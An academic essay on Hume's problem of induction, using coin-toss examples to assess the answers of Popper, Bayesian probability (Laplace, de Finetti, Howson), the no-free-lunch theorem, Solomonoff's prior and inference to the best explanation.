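Custom is also a poor guide to which expectations to trust. Many gamblers expect tails after a run of heads, and this comes to them as naturally as expecting another head. Hume offers rules for judging causes and effects to separate good inferences from bad ones, but people learn to trust such rules from experience, so the rules depend on custom too. Much of science is also not instinctive, so a statistician can't rely on instinct to choose between two forecasting methods.

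Nathan objects to Hume's reassurance that we cannot break the habit of making inferences about the future. That reassurance is itself a judgement about the future, and by Hume's own argument nobody can justify it. Nathan also wonders whether nostalgia for lost certainty might outweigh the impulse to accept the inevitable.

Hume can accept the first point without contradicting himself, because he does not use the permanence of the habit as a premise in a justification of induction. Custom leads him to believe that the habit will last, just as it leads him to believe that bread will nourish him. The reassurance is therefore another forecast, so it does not help a person who doubts whether to trust forecasts, although she will probably go on making them.

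### Popper's science without induction

Popper agreed with Hume that induction has no rational justification, and he admitted that he and everyone else have faith in the uniformity of nature. But he treated this faith as a psychological fact and denied that science depends on it. In *Logik der Forschung* (1934; published in English as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, 1959), he argued that scientists propose hypotheses and then try to refute them.

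Popper's approach relies on the fact that no number of heads can prove that a coin always lands heads, but a single tail disproves it. If the hypothesis is true, the next toss will be heads; the toss is tails; so the hypothesis is false. This form of argument, called *modus tollens*, is deductive, so Ayer's dilemma does not affect it. If the toss lands heads instead, the hypothesis has survived a test. Popper denies that this makes it more probable. He says only that it is better "corroborated", to a degree that depends on how many tests it has survived and how varied and severe they were.

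Popper also reverses the usual advice to prefer the most probable hypothesis. "This coin always lands heads" rules out more than "this coin usually lands heads", so it is more informative, easier to refute and less likely to be true. Popper tells scientists to propose bold hypotheses like the first and to test them as hard as they can.

Ayer pointed out in his 1959 review that the hypothesis that a coin is fair poses a difficulty for this account. The hypothesis is compatible with any run of results, because even after a billion tails in a row, enough heads might follow to restore the balance. Popper therefore adds a methodological rule that scientists should treat such a hypothesis as refuted once the observed frequency is far enough from the predicted one. A fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row only about once in a million sets of twenty tosses, so a scientist who saw this might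 well reject the hypothesis, but would be deciding to reject it rather than deducing that it is false. Since much of science consists of hypotheses about probability, deduction plays a smaller part in science than Popper's account first suggests.

### Choosing which theory to act on

Ayer's main complaint against Popper was that a hypothesis's survival so far gives no reason to expect it to survive in future. He concluded that Popper had not answered Hume, and doubted that Popper would claim to have.

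Salmon argued that Popper either says nothing about the future or relies on induction after all. If science contains only observations and deductions from them, then saying that "all ravens are black" has survived every test means only that nobody has observed a raven of another colour. This is less informative than a list of the ravens people have seen, and it implies nothing about the next one. To make predictions, scientists must select a hypothesis that goes beyond their observations, and Popper tells them to use corroboration to select it. But Hume's argument applies to every step whose conclusion goes beyond its premises, so it applies to this one, even if Popper does not call it induction.

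After twenty heads, one surviving hypothesis is that the coin always lands heads. Another is that it lands heads twenty times and then always tails. Both have passed the same tests, but the first predicts heads on the next toss and the second predicts tails. The gambler has to bet on one of them. If Popper can't advise her, his account of science doesn't help her. If he advises her to bet on heads because of the record, he is treating the record as a guide to the future.

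In *Rational Prediction*, Salmon (1981) returned to this problem and accepted that Popper could legitimately claim to have solved it if there were a rational basis for preferring one unrefuted generalisation to another when making a prediction. Conjectures and Refutations' *Salmon on rational prediction* (2020) quotes Popper's 1974 answer that we may prefer conjectures that are "highly informative" and have so far stood up to criticism. That is good advice for someone choosing a hypothesis to test next, since she will learn a lot if it fails. But the gambler wants her prediction to be true, and being informative does not make a hypothesis more likely to be true.

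Popper's followers have replied to Salmon with an example from engineering. Critical Rationalism's *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010) argues that aircraft designers use the best available theories of aerodynamics because otherwise there would be an unexplained discrepancy between their reasons for choosing a design and the best theories about the world in which the aircraft will fly. They also test components in wind tunnels and fit a black box to find out what went wrong if the aircraft fails. The reply describes all of this as conjecture and criticism. It adds that Salmon is asking for something impossible, because an argument that made a prediction probable would need premises and rules already shown to be probable, and so on without end.

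In the discussion that follows, Peter D. Jones objects that Popperians are not entitled to say that well-tested theories have proved reliable, because that appeals to induction. Alan Forrester answers that he does not have to say they will be reliable. In his view, a conjecture is either right or wrong, and by refuting one he gets rid of a bad idea.

Forrester's answer is consistent, but it has a serious drawback. A black box is useful after a crash, but a passenger wants to know before she boards whether an aircraft that relies on well-tested theories is more likely to stay up than one that relies on an untested theory. If nobody has a reason to expect well-tested theories to be reliable, nobody can tell her that it is.

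Popper's own school has argued about this. John Watkins, who published his own attempted solution in 1984, objected that Popper brought induction back in by combining corroboration with the idea that theories can be closer to or further from the truth. Taliga (2004), in *Against Watkins*, replies that on Popper's theory there is no good positive reason for *any* conjecture. That clears Popper of relying on induction, but it doesn't answer the passenger's question.

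### Deutsch on explanation

The physicist David Deutsch develops Popper's view in *The Fabric of Reality*, offering a way to choose between theories that have survived the same tests. The essay *Dissolving the Problem of Induction*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, presents his argument. Deutsch objects that inductivists treat a generalised prediction as a new theory. He argues that scientists value theories for solving problems by explaining things, and that a theory's predictions "cannot be severed" from the rest of its content without spoiling the explanation.

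Suppose the gambler examines the coin and finds a head on both sides. This explains the first twenty heads and implies that the next toss will be heads too. Someone who predicts tails must explain what will happen to the coin before the next toss. If they can't, their theory raises a new problem without solving any. The gambler doesn't need to add a principle that the future resembles the past, because her theory about the coin already applies to past and future tosses alike.

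This explains why scientists ignore contrived rivals such as "heads twenty times and then tails". But commenters on the essay point out that people often need to predict things they can't yet explain. Doctors have to forecast the course of a new disease before they understand it, and our ancestors had to avoid the berry that made them ill the day before without knowing any biochemistry. The essayist replies that extending a pattern is usually reasonable because a stable causal mechanism produces it, and science has found many such mechanisms. One commenter then asks how anyone knows that the mechanisms will stay the same, which is Hume's question about the secret powers of bread.

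The essay also concedes that its account of science relies on Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, which its author considers easier to justify than induction. Even so, anyone who acts on the best explanation is betting that the world will not change in ways that nobody can explain. The twenty tosses do not entail that it won't, and neither does the discovery that the coin has two heads, since coins could conceivably start to change in mid-air.

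### Whether anything is lost

Bertrand Russell thought that if Hume's problem has no solution, "there is no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity". Strawson would say that a gambler with good inductive evidence for heads lacks nothing, because she already has everything people mean by a justification. Hume thinks she lacks a reason that connects the past tosses to the next one, but will expect heads without it. Popper gives up the most, because he denies that her evidence makes heads even probable. He can accept this because he thinks science advances by finding errors and does not need to show that its predictions are likely to be true.

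Salmon considered the loss serious because science is supposed to give us knowledge of things nobody has observed. If we have no justification for believing that it does, he thought, we have no reason to prefer science to voodoo. Strawson could answer that voodoo does not meet our standards of evidence, and Popper that its practitioners do not try to refute it. Hume could add that nobody who has been burned needs an argument to keep away from fire. These differences are real, but none of them is a reason to expect science to make better predictions than voodoo tomorrow.

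## Coin sequences and the appeal to probability

Hume's first horn does not rule out an a priori proof that heads is *likely* on the next toss, and mathematicians and philosophers have looked for one in probability theory since the eighteenth century. A coin is a good test case because we can list every possible outcome.

### Two answers from the same ten heads

Suppose a coin has landed heads on its first ten tosses. Eleven tosses can turn out in 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways, and the ten heads rule out all but two of them, ten heads followed by another head and ten heads followed by a tail. The probability that the eleventh toss is heads therefore depends on how probable those two sequences were, relative to each other, before the first toss.

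A natural start is to treat all 2,048 sequences as equally likely, since we have no reason to favour any of them. Eleven heads then has a probability of 1/2,048, and so does ten heads followed by a tail. After ten heads, the probability of another head is therefore 1/2. It would still be 1/2 after a million heads, so someone who starts this way never learns anything about the next toss from the earlier ones.

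Another natural assumption is that the coin has an unknown bias, a fixed chance *p* of landing heads on each toss, and that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given *p*, eleven heads in a row have probability *p*¹¹, and ten heads followed by a tail have probability *p*¹⁰(1 − *p*). Averaging over all values of *p* gives 1/12 for the first sequence and 1/132 for the second. The first is eleven times as probable, so after ten heads the probability of heads on the eleventh toss is 11/12.

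We can get the same numbers without calculus. If every bias is equally likely, so is every total number of heads in eleven tosses. There are twelve possible totals, from zero to eleven, so each has a probability of 1/12. Only one sequence contains eleven heads, so its probability is 1/12. Eleven sequences contain exactly ten heads, and the 1/12 is divided equally among them, so each has a probability of 1/132.

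The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the general formula, now called the rule of succession. If a coin has landed heads *r* times in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The philosopher Colin Howson remarks in *A Logic of Induction* that this result seemed to refute Hume. Laplace had not assumed that the future resembles the past, yet his formula gives the gambler a reason to expect more heads.

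But before anyone tossed the coin, the prior already made a sequence of eleven heads eleven times as probable as ten heads followed by a tail. Observing ten heads eliminated the other 2,046 sequences and left that ratio unchanged. The two calculations use the same data and differ only in their priors.

This holds generally. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two hypotheses both entail the evidence, the evidence does not change the ratio of their probabilities. Karl Popper called this "shattering" and concluded that favourable evidence leaves everything as it was. That conclusion is too strong, since the ten heads did raise the probability of eleven heads from 1/12 to 11/12 by eliminating other sequences. But Popper is right about the two remaining sequences, which are the ones the gambler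 needs to compare.

### Bayes' rule and exchangeability

Laplace's calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a hypothesis H before and after some evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, and P(E given H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Evidence makes a hypothesis more probable if P(E given H) is higher than the overall probability of E. Ten heads have a probability of about 0.35 if the coin's bias is 0.9, but only about 0.001 if the coin is fair, so they make high biases more probable and middling ones less probable. If all biases start out equally likely, ten heads raise the probability that the bias is above 0.9 from 0.1 to about 0.69. Adopting the new probabilities on learning E is called conditionalisation, and people who reason this way are called Bayesians.

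A follower of Hume can object that Laplace assumes the coin has a chance of landing heads, and that this chance will be the same on the next toss as on the earlier ones. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed how to do without such chances. He started from exchangeability, the assumption that the order of observations makes no difference to their probability. Someone who assumes this about the coin thinks that two heads followed by a tail are as likely as a tail followed by two heads.

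De Finetti's theorem, which *The Bayesian Way* (2025) presents as a foundation for Bayesian statistics, concerns infinite exchangeable sequences. It states that the probability of any particular run of *n* tosses with *r* heads is some weighted average of *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʳ over the possible values of *p*, with the same weights for every run. A gambler with exchangeable probabilities therefore bets exactly as if the coin had an unknown bias, even if she does not believe in biases. The weights represent her opinion about how often the coin will land heads in the long run.

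Exchangeability alone does not make anyone learn from experience. The prior that treats all sequences as equally likely is exchangeable, but it puts all its weight on *p* = 1/2. To learn, the gambler must give some weight to other biases. In a finite sequence, exchangeable probabilities can even favour a different outcome from those seen so far. For example, the probabilities are exchangeable when someone draws cards without replacement from a shuffled pack of 26 red and 26 black cards, but after ten red cards she should expect a black one, since 26 of the remaining 42 are black.

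Assuming exchangeability also prevents people from learning some patterns. If the first ten tosses alternate between heads and tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 6/12 on the eleventh, because the rule uses only the total numbers of heads and tails.

Schwarz, in *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, asks why anyone's prior should be exchangeable. The probability calculus allows a person to start out confident that the coin will land heads ten times and then tails. After seeing ten heads, she will be confident that the next toss will land tails.

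This gambler can even have exchangeable probabilities if she describes the tosses differently. Schwarz shows this with invented colour words for ravens, and the same argument works for a coin. She could say that a toss lands "hails" if it is one of the first ten and lands heads, or a later one and lands tails. If the first ten tosses all land heads, they also all land hails. If she then applies Laplace's rule to hails, she gives hails a probability of 11/12 on the eleventh toss, so she expects tails.

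The philosopher Brian Skyrms, Schwarz's opponent, points out that anyone with exchangeable probabilities over *some* description of the tosses will expect past frequencies to continue under that description. Schwarz agrees, but objects that Skyrms has given no reason to call the other gambler irrational, and calls this "capitulation" to the sceptic. De Finetti's theorem helps explain how people learn. They could not keep track of a separate probability for every possible sequence, but with exchangeable probabilities they need to remember only a few numbers. However, the theorem doesn't answer Hume's question of why we should expect heads rather than tails, because it applies equally to the gambler who expects hails.

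### Indifferent between which possibilities?

Both original calculations rely on the principle of indifference, under which we give possibilities equal probability if we have no reason to favour one over another. Laplace built it into his definition of probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of "equally possible" ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* reports a familiar criticism that this definition is circular, because "equally possible" seems to mean "equally probable".

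The principle also gives inconsistent answers when the possibilities are listed differently. Howson (2000), in *Hume's Problem*, adapts an example from John Maynard Keynes. A book's cover is red, green or violet, and we have no idea which. It is either red or not red, so the principle gives red a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, green and violet each get 1/2, and the three probabilities add up to more than 1.

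Choosing the most detailed list, with one entry for each colour, is not a general solution, because some problems have no most detailed list. In another of Howson's examples, a glass contains a mixture with at least as much water as wine and at most twice as much. We can describe the mixture by its ratio of water to wine or of wine to water, and neither ratio is more basic than the other. If we are indifferent about the ratio of water to wine, which lies between 1 and 2, the probability that it exceeds 3/2 is 1/2. If we are instead indifferent about the ratio of wine to water, which lies between 1/2 and 1, the probability of the same state of affairs is 1/3.

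The coin's bias has this problem too. Someone might be indifferent about the chance of two heads in a row, *p*², instead of the chance of one head, *p*. The probability of heads on the first toss is then 2/3 instead of 1/2, and after ten heads it is 12/13 instead of 11/12. These two gamblers disagree less and less as the heads accumulate, but neither will ever agree with someone who is indifferent between sequences.

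A finite number of tosses does have a most detailed list of possibilities, the list of sequences. Applying the principle of indifference to that list amounts to certainty that the coin is fair and its tosses independent, though it may seem the most modest choice. Someone who starts this way is more than 99.99 per cent sure that a million tosses will include between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent heads. Schurz (2019), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, calls this the most "induction-hostile" prior imaginable. He sees no objective answer to whether it is more natural to be indifferent between sequences or between long-run frequencies, because every prior is biased in some respect.

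### Are most sequences friendly to induction?

In *The Problem of the Problem of Induction*, White (2015) tries to escape the first horn of Ayer's dilemma by starting from equally likely sequences. He thinks we need a justification for regarding our inductive methods as reliable that doesn't depend on using them, and that the principle of indifference can supply it.

In *Fool Me Once*, Barnett and Li explain his argument, in which we imagine being apprentice demons who try to write a sequence of heads and tails that will make an inductive reasoner fail. A long run of heads won't work, because she will soon start predicting heads correctly. A patternless sequence is not much better, because she will make no predictions without a pattern to extend. Our best hope is to build up a pattern and then break it. But if we keep writing four heads followed by four tails, she will notice the larger pattern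 and predict that too.

It therefore seems easy to write a sequence on which induction does very well and hard to write one on which it does very badly. By contrast, a steady run of heads is enough to defeat someone who always predicts the less frequent result. White concludes that if every sequence is equally likely, induction is more likely to be reliable than unreliable.

But this is the same prior on which ten heads have no bearing on the eleventh toss. Barnett and Li compare White's argument to a plan for winning at a roulette wheel that is half red and half black. All sequences of colours are equally likely, so if White were right, a gambler could expect to make money by betting on whatever patterns had appeared so far, which is impossible. After any record, exactly as many of the possible sequences continue with red as with black, so each prediction is as likely to be wrong as right.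 If a correct prediction scores +1, an incorrect one −1 and no prediction 0, every method therefore has an expected total of 0.

In *Some Questions About the Problem of the Problem of Induction*, Cariani (2015) does not object to a suitably restricted principle of indifference, which explains why a randomly chosen string of letters is unlikely to be the text of *Moby Dick*. According to Schurz, Cariani replies with a method that stops making predictions whenever its success rate falls below a certain level. This makes it hard for the method to fail badly, but Cariani does not suggest that it defeats scepticism about induction.

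Barnett and Li use a simpler method of this kind, which they call "Fool Me Once". For the coin, it predicts heads until the first tail and then makes no more predictions. It can never score less than −1, and a long opening run of heads gives it a high score. But it scores −1 on the half of all sequences that begin with a tail. With three tosses, it scores −1 on four sequences, 0 on two, +1 on one and +3 on one, for a total of 0.

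Barnett and Li argue that induction is "shy" in the same way, because inductive reasoners stop making predictions of a certain type once such predictions have failed. They illustrate this with a rule that predicts whichever result has been more frequent so far and makes no prediction when the two are tied. The rule scores +4 on two of the 32 possible sequences of five tosses and never scores below −2, but its score is positive on only 12 sequences and negative on 16. White is right that great successes are more common than great failures, but small failures are common enough to cancel out the great successes.

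### The no-free-lunch theorem

Schurz generalises this objection with a version of the no-free-lunch theorem, which the computer scientist David Wolpert proved for learning algorithms in 1996. The theorem covers every method that predicts heads or tails before each toss and whose predictions depend only on the tosses so far. For any *n* and *k*, all such methods get exactly *k* predictions right on the same number of sequences of *n* tosses.

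The proof starts with any method and any scoresheet of *n* entries, each "right" or "wrong". Exactly one sequence of tosses produces that scoresheet. The method's first prediction is fixed, because there are no earlier tosses for it to depend on. If the first entry is "right", the first toss must match the prediction, and if it is "wrong", the toss must be the opposite. The first toss then determines the second prediction, which together with the second entry determines the second toss. The same reasoning determines each later toss.

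So scoresheets and sequences match up one to one. Whatever the method, the number of scoresheets with *k* "right" entries is the number of ways to choose *k* places out of *n*, written C(*n*, *k*). If all 2ⁿ sequences are equally likely, every method has a probability of C(*n*, *k*)/2ⁿ of getting exactly *k* predictions right, the same as the probability of getting *k* heads in *n* tosses of a fair coin.

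Three tosses are few enough to check by hand. In the table, the majority method predicts whichever result has been more frequent so far, or heads at the start and when the counts are tied. The counter-inductive method always predicts the opposite.

| Sequence | Majority method's predictions | Majority method's score | Counter-inductive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | H, H, H | 3 | 0 |
| HHT | H, H, H | 2 | 1 |
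| HTH | H, H, H | 2 | 1 |
| HTT | H, H, H | 1 | 2 |
| THH | H, T, H | 1 | 2 |
| THT | H, T, H | 0 | 3 |
| TTH | H, T, T | 1 | 2 |
| TTT | H, T, T | 2 | 1 |

The majority method scores 3 on one sequence, 2 on three, 1 on three and 0 on one. Counter-induction gets the same scores equally often, though on different sequences. It predicts every toss correctly in the sequence tail, head, tail, and in longer sequences it keeps succeeding as long as the results alternate.

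White would say that a sophisticated inductive reasoner notices the alternation. She could look for repeated pairs of tosses instead of single results, but a sequence such as head, tail, tail, head repeated forever defeats the version of her method that Schurz defines. If she looks for blocks of four, a demon can choose another sequence to defeat her. However many patterns she checks for, she needs a rule for choosing between them when they disagree, and with that rule she is using a single method to which the theorem applies.

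This version of the theorem does not cover methods that sometimes make no prediction, which White allows, so Schurz proves a weaker version for them. He lets a method predict any number *r* from 0 to 1, and scores it *r* if the coin lands heads and 1 − *r* if it lands tails. Making no prediction counts as predicting 0.5. If all sequences are equally likely, heads and tails each have a probability of 1/2 whatever has happened so far, so the expected score is *r*/2 + (1 − *r*)/2 = 1/2. Cautious methods have fewer very good and very bad results than bold ones, but the same average score.

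Schurz leaves open one reading of White's thesis, that there are more sequences on which at least one inductive method does well than sequences on which at least one counter-inductive method does. He suspects that this is false but has not proved it. He adds that even if true, it would not help much, because no single method does well on all the sequences that suit one inductive method or another.

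The theorem proves that induction is no better than guessing, but only for someone who treats all sequences as equally likely. Someone who starts by treating all biases of the coin as equally likely can expect the majority method to do better than chance. White needed a neutral prior that favours induction, but the one he chose guarantees that no method has an advantage.

### Ayer's horse race

Supporters of logical probability, such as Keynes and Carnap, would say that the choice of prior is not arbitrary, because logic fixes how far evidence supports a conclusion. For a coin, one of Carnap's systems gives the same answer as Laplace's rule. If that system is correct, it is a truth of logic that the next toss has a probability of 11/12 of landing heads, given ten heads in ten tosses.

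Ayer attacked this idea in 1957 with a horse-race example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. A bettor has several pieces of evidence about a horse. The horse has one probability of winning relative to the first piece, another relative to the second, and a third relative to all the evidence together. It is common sense to use the third. But if probability is a logical relation, all three probability statements are logically true, and Ayer asks what makes one a better guide than the others.

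Carnap answered that we should use our total evidence. Ayer asked why. The reply that people who use all their evidence are right more often can only mean, on this theory, that they are *probably* right more often, relative to some body of evidence. This gives the gambler another logical truth but no reason to act on it. Similarly, "heads has a probability of 1/2 relative to no tosses" and "heads has a probability of 11/12 relative to ten heads" may both be true, and neither implies that the gambler should rely on the second.

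A supporter of logical probability might reply that logic never determines how we should use it, since it determines what follows from our premises but not which premises to accept. The comparison is imperfect because valid deductions from true premises never contradict one another, whereas here two logical truths support different bets. The statistician I. J. Good gave a better answer in 1967 by proving that a person who maximises her expected gain can never expect to lose by taking account of free evidence. But she has to calculate that expectation from her own probabilities, so the proof will convince her only if she already trusts them.

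Ayer's argument shows that even if there are logical probabilities, they could not guide anyone's bets without a further principle. Frank Ramsey, who helped to found the modern Bayesian view, had already made a more basic objection, that the logical relations on which Keynes built his theory do not appear to exist. The coin example supports Ramsey, since both priors are coherent and it is hard to see what *logical* mistake someone makes by treating all sequences as equally likely.

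Ayer did not think defining probability as frequency would help either. An event belongs to many classes, and its frequency differs between them. This coin has landed heads on every toss, while coins in general land heads on about half. The gambler cannot determine from these frequencies which class of tosses to use for the eleventh toss.

### Priors that favour simplicity

Laplace's prior has a defect even for people who are happy to start from biases. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, points out that it gives zero probability to the hypothesis that an event will *always* happen, however often it has happened so far, so no record could support a law. After ten heads, the probability that the next toss lands heads is 11/12, but the probability that the next hundred all land heads is only 11/111, and this falls towards zero as the number of future tosses grows.

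The physicist Harold Jeffreys dealt with this by giving simple hypotheses extra prior probability. He put half of the prior probability on "always heads" and spread the other half evenly over the coin's possible biases. After ten heads, "always heads" has a probability of 11/12, and heads on the next toss has a probability of 143/144. Costa objects that this fixes the arithmetic but leaves the problem unsolved, because Jeffreys could not have learned from any data how much prior probability to give "always heads".

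In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a more general prior. It covers every sequence that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs, halving the weight for each extra bit. A program that prints heads for ever is very short. One that prints ten heads and then tails for ever must also contain the number ten. If that makes it eight bits longer, its sequence starts out 256 times less probable than endless heads.

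Someone using Solomonoff's prior can detect patterns that someone using Laplace's cannot. Schurz treats Solomonoff's prior as a generalisation of the idea behind Laplace's, that all frequencies are equally likely, but the two priors can differ sharply. Ten tosses that alternate between heads and tails form a very simple sequence. Laplace's prior gives it a probability of 1/2,772, which is less than the 1/1,024 it would have if all sequences were equally likely. Someone using Solomonoff's prior would eventually expect the alternation to continue.

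In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue that Solomonoff essentially solved the problem of induction. Someone who uses his prior will eventually predict well in any environment that a computer program could describe, without knowing beforehand which program it is. However, there is no fixed number of tosses by which this must happen. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which "ten heads and then tails" is a single basic instruction. Program lengths in any two such languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, so the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, but this doesn't help someone who has seen ten tosses and must bet on the eleventh. Rathmanner and Hutter also acknowledge that no computer can calculate Solomonoff's probabilities exactly.

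Hume would ask why we should expect the world to be simple. Rathmanner and Hutter say that the no-free-lunch theorem relies on an absurd assumption, because "it is clear that our world is massively structured". But this is clear from what people have observed so far, and to conclude that the unobserved part of the world has structure too is an induction, so this defence of the prior meets the second horn of the dilemma. They could instead say that favouring simplicity is rational a priori, but they would then need an argument for that claim. The success of Solomonoff's method in computable environments does not provide one, because it does not show that our environment is computable.

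### Howson on consistency and the starting assumption

Howson thinks that Hume was right and that Bayesians should say so. He compares probability to deductive logic, which determines what follows from our premises but doesn't supply them. The rules of probability are likewise rules of consistency, and they determine how a person should combine her prior with what she observes. A sound inductive inference needs at least one premise besides the data. This premise, which Howson calls an inductive assumption, gives some of the possibilities that fit the data more weight than others. Laplace's gambler assumes that all biases are equally likely. If she then sees ten heads, she must give the next head a probability of 11/12 or be inconsistent. Howson regards this account as a solution to the problem of induction, but it does not justify the gambler's assumption.

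Howson argues that we can't avoid a special assumption by ruling nothing out. If a hypothesis starts with any probability above zero, Bayes' rule makes it more probable each time it correctly predicts a result that was not already certain. But we can't give every hypothesis a probability above zero. At most two rival hypotheses can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on, so we can number all the hypotheses with a probability above zero. There are too many infinite sequences of heads and tails to number in this way, so almost all of them must have a probability of zero. "Always heads" can therefore become probable only if someone has chosen to start it above zero.

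Costa agrees with Howson that probability is a matter of consistency, but draws a more optimistic conclusion. Following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, he argues that the problem of induction disappears once we stop trying to prove that nature is uniform and aim only for coherent beliefs. In his view, we need only show that expecting the sun to rise tomorrow is the most consistent attitude, given what we know. But the gambler who treats all sequences as equally likely is also consistent, and so is the one who expects hails, so coherence cannot favour Laplace's gambler over either. In *Why Not Bayes*, Norton makes the general point that consistency is never enough for a logic of induction, which must also exclude or discount possibilities that involve no contradiction.

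Martin and colleagues are more critical of the Bayesian approach. They revive an argument by Popper and David Miller that evidence never supports the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond it. If the hypothesis is that all eleven tosses land heads, and the evidence is that the first ten did, Popper and Miller identify this part as the claim that *if* the first ten land heads, so does the eleventh. This claim counts as true whenever the first ten are not all heads. On Laplace's prior, its probability is 131/132 before any tosses and only 11/12 after ten heads, so the evidence apparently counts against it.

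The calculation is correct, but the "if" claim was so probable at first only because the first ten tosses would probably include a tail, which would have made the claim true automatically. The ten heads removed that possibility. The gambler wants to know whether the eleventh toss will land heads, and the probability of that has risen from 1/2 to 11/12.

Martin and colleagues propose to replace probabilities with degrees of possibility. "A or B" can be more probable than either A or B alone, but it is only as possible as the more possible of the two. This prevents people from gaining confidence in a claim just by making it vaguer. The method may well be a better tool for statisticians, but it starts from a model of the process, such as independent tosses with a fixed chance of heads. Hume's question about the eleventh toss is partly about whether that model fits reality, which Martin and colleagues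 set aside.

De Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, challenges Howson's view that we can justify how people change their beliefs without justifying the beliefs they start with. De Canson argues that the first cannot be justified without the second. Conditionalisation requires a person to keep as much of her prior beliefs as the new evidence allows. If those beliefs are mere prejudice, it is hard to see why she should preserve them.

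Howson could reply that deductive logic has the same limitation. If someone's premises entail an absurd conclusion, she doesn't have to believe it, because she can give up a premise instead. Likewise, probability might require only that the gambler either conditionalise or revise her prior. De Canson objects that this weaker reading doesn't settle what she should believe after ten heads. That is true, but Howson can accept it if he claims no more for probability than for deduction. He then has to give up the idea that Bayes' rule determines how she should change her mind. She may expect heads on the eleventh toss, or decide that she should have started by treating all sequences as equally likely.

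## Arguments from explanation and from sampling

The gambler must supply her own starting assumption, because the rules of probability don't provide one. If she could show by reflection alone that one assumption is better than another, the first horn of the dilemma would fail. Ayer thought this impossible, but other philosophers have looked to the nature of experience, the way we explain things, and the mathematics of sampling for an a priori reason to expect heads.

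### Kant on causes

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that people can know some synthetic truths a priori, including that every event has a cause. Hume had looked for the source of the idea of causation in experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant reversed this by arguing that people can have experience only because they already apply certain concepts, including causation, to what they sense. In his example, someone looking over a house may see the roof before or after the foundations, but someone watching a ship drift downstream has to see it upstream first. Her impressions come one after another in both cases, but Kant thought she can regard the second series as something that happened to the ship only if she supposes that a rule fixes its order, and therefore that what happened has a cause.

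Philosophers still dispute whether this proves that events have causes, or only that we must think of them as having causes. But even if Kant is right, his argument doesn't help the gambler, because a tail would have a cause too. The conditions that make experience possible don't guarantee that whatever caused the first twenty heads is still at work, since she could also experience a tail.

A principle general enough to support every induction also can't be used to tell good inductions from bad ones. Broad (1920) considered the theory that all inductions share a single premise about nature. If they did, conclusions drawn from equally careful observations would all be equally probable, because the premise and the form of the argument would be the same each time. He called this result "preposterous". For example, a woman who has been under forty on every birthday so far can be as sure of her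 observations as someone who has always found bread nourishing, but the conclusion that she will always be under forty is much less probable than the conclusion that bread will go on nourishing people.

Some rationalists rely on more specific principles. Johns (2022), in *The Problem of Induction and "Inference to the Best Explanation"*, sketches an argument that the sun will probably rise tomorrow. If space is the same in every direction, a theorem of the mathematician Emmy Noether implies that a spinning body keeps spinning at the same rate unless something outside acts on it, so the earth will go on turning. Johns admits that this premise about space is not a truth of logic, since space could have differed from one direction to another. He appeals to the idea that a wise creator would not have made it that way. A sceptic has no reason to accept this, and even someone who does must also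 assume that space will still be the same in every direction tomorrow.

### From a run of heads to a lasting bias

David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster start from past observations instead of a principle about all events. They use inference to the best explanation, the rule that whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence is probably true. They regard this rule as rational a priori and different from simply extending a pattern.

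The first step of their argument is that a long run of heads calls for an explanation, because each further head makes it less plausible that the run is due to chance. Saying that the coin always lands heads does not explain the run if this only summarises how the tosses turn out. Armstrong's reasoning, as Beebee (2011) sets it out in *Necessary Connections and the Problem of Induction*, is that the summary combines two claims, that the observed tosses landed heads and that the unobserved ones do too. The first repeats what needs explaining, and the second has no bearing on it. Something must therefore *make* the coin land heads, such as a bias.

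The second step is to infer that the bias lasts. If *m* of *n* tosses landed heads, the best explanation is supposed to be that the coin has an *m*/*n* chance of landing heads, on later tosses as well as earlier ones. For regularities without exceptions, Armstrong appeals to laws of nature. In his view, a law that all Fs are Gs is a relation between two properties, in which being F necessitates being G, and not just the fact that all Fs are Gs. If there is such a law, it follows deductively that unobserved Fs are also Gs, so the only inference that could go wrong is the one from the observed cases to the law.

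Bhogal, in *Induction and the Glue of the World*, gives persuasive examples of how prediction depends on explanation. Suppose that everyone in a medical sample who has a certain gene also has anaemia, but the researchers believe this is a coincidence. They should not expect the same pattern outside the sample. Similarly, between 2000 and 2009 the amount of cheese Americans ate closely tracked the number who died tangled in their bedsheets, but nobody should forecast such deaths from cheese sales. Another example comes from Galen Strawson, P. F. Strawson's son. A device sets the colour of every pixel on a screen at random ten times a second, and by luck the screen has so far shown a woman entering a house and putting on a kettle. Anyone who knows about the device should expect random coloured dots next, not a boiling kettle.

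These examples support the first step. A gambler who believes that a fair coin has landed heads twenty times by luck should not expect another head, unless she has special information, such as a trustworthy oracle's word that the luck will continue. But a pattern can have an explanation and still end, as when a trick coin produces a run of heads and someone then swaps it for an ordinary one.

### Laws that have held so far

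Beebee objects to the second step. She grants that necessary connections would best explain a regularity that held at all times. But until someone has justified induction, the only regularity that needs explaining is the one observed so far. "These properties have been necessarily connected so far" explains it just as well as "these properties are necessarily connected at all times". To get from the first explanation to the second, one must infer that a connection that has held so far will continue to hold, which is an induction. In the same way, a coin's bias need only have lasted for twenty tosses to fully explain twenty heads.

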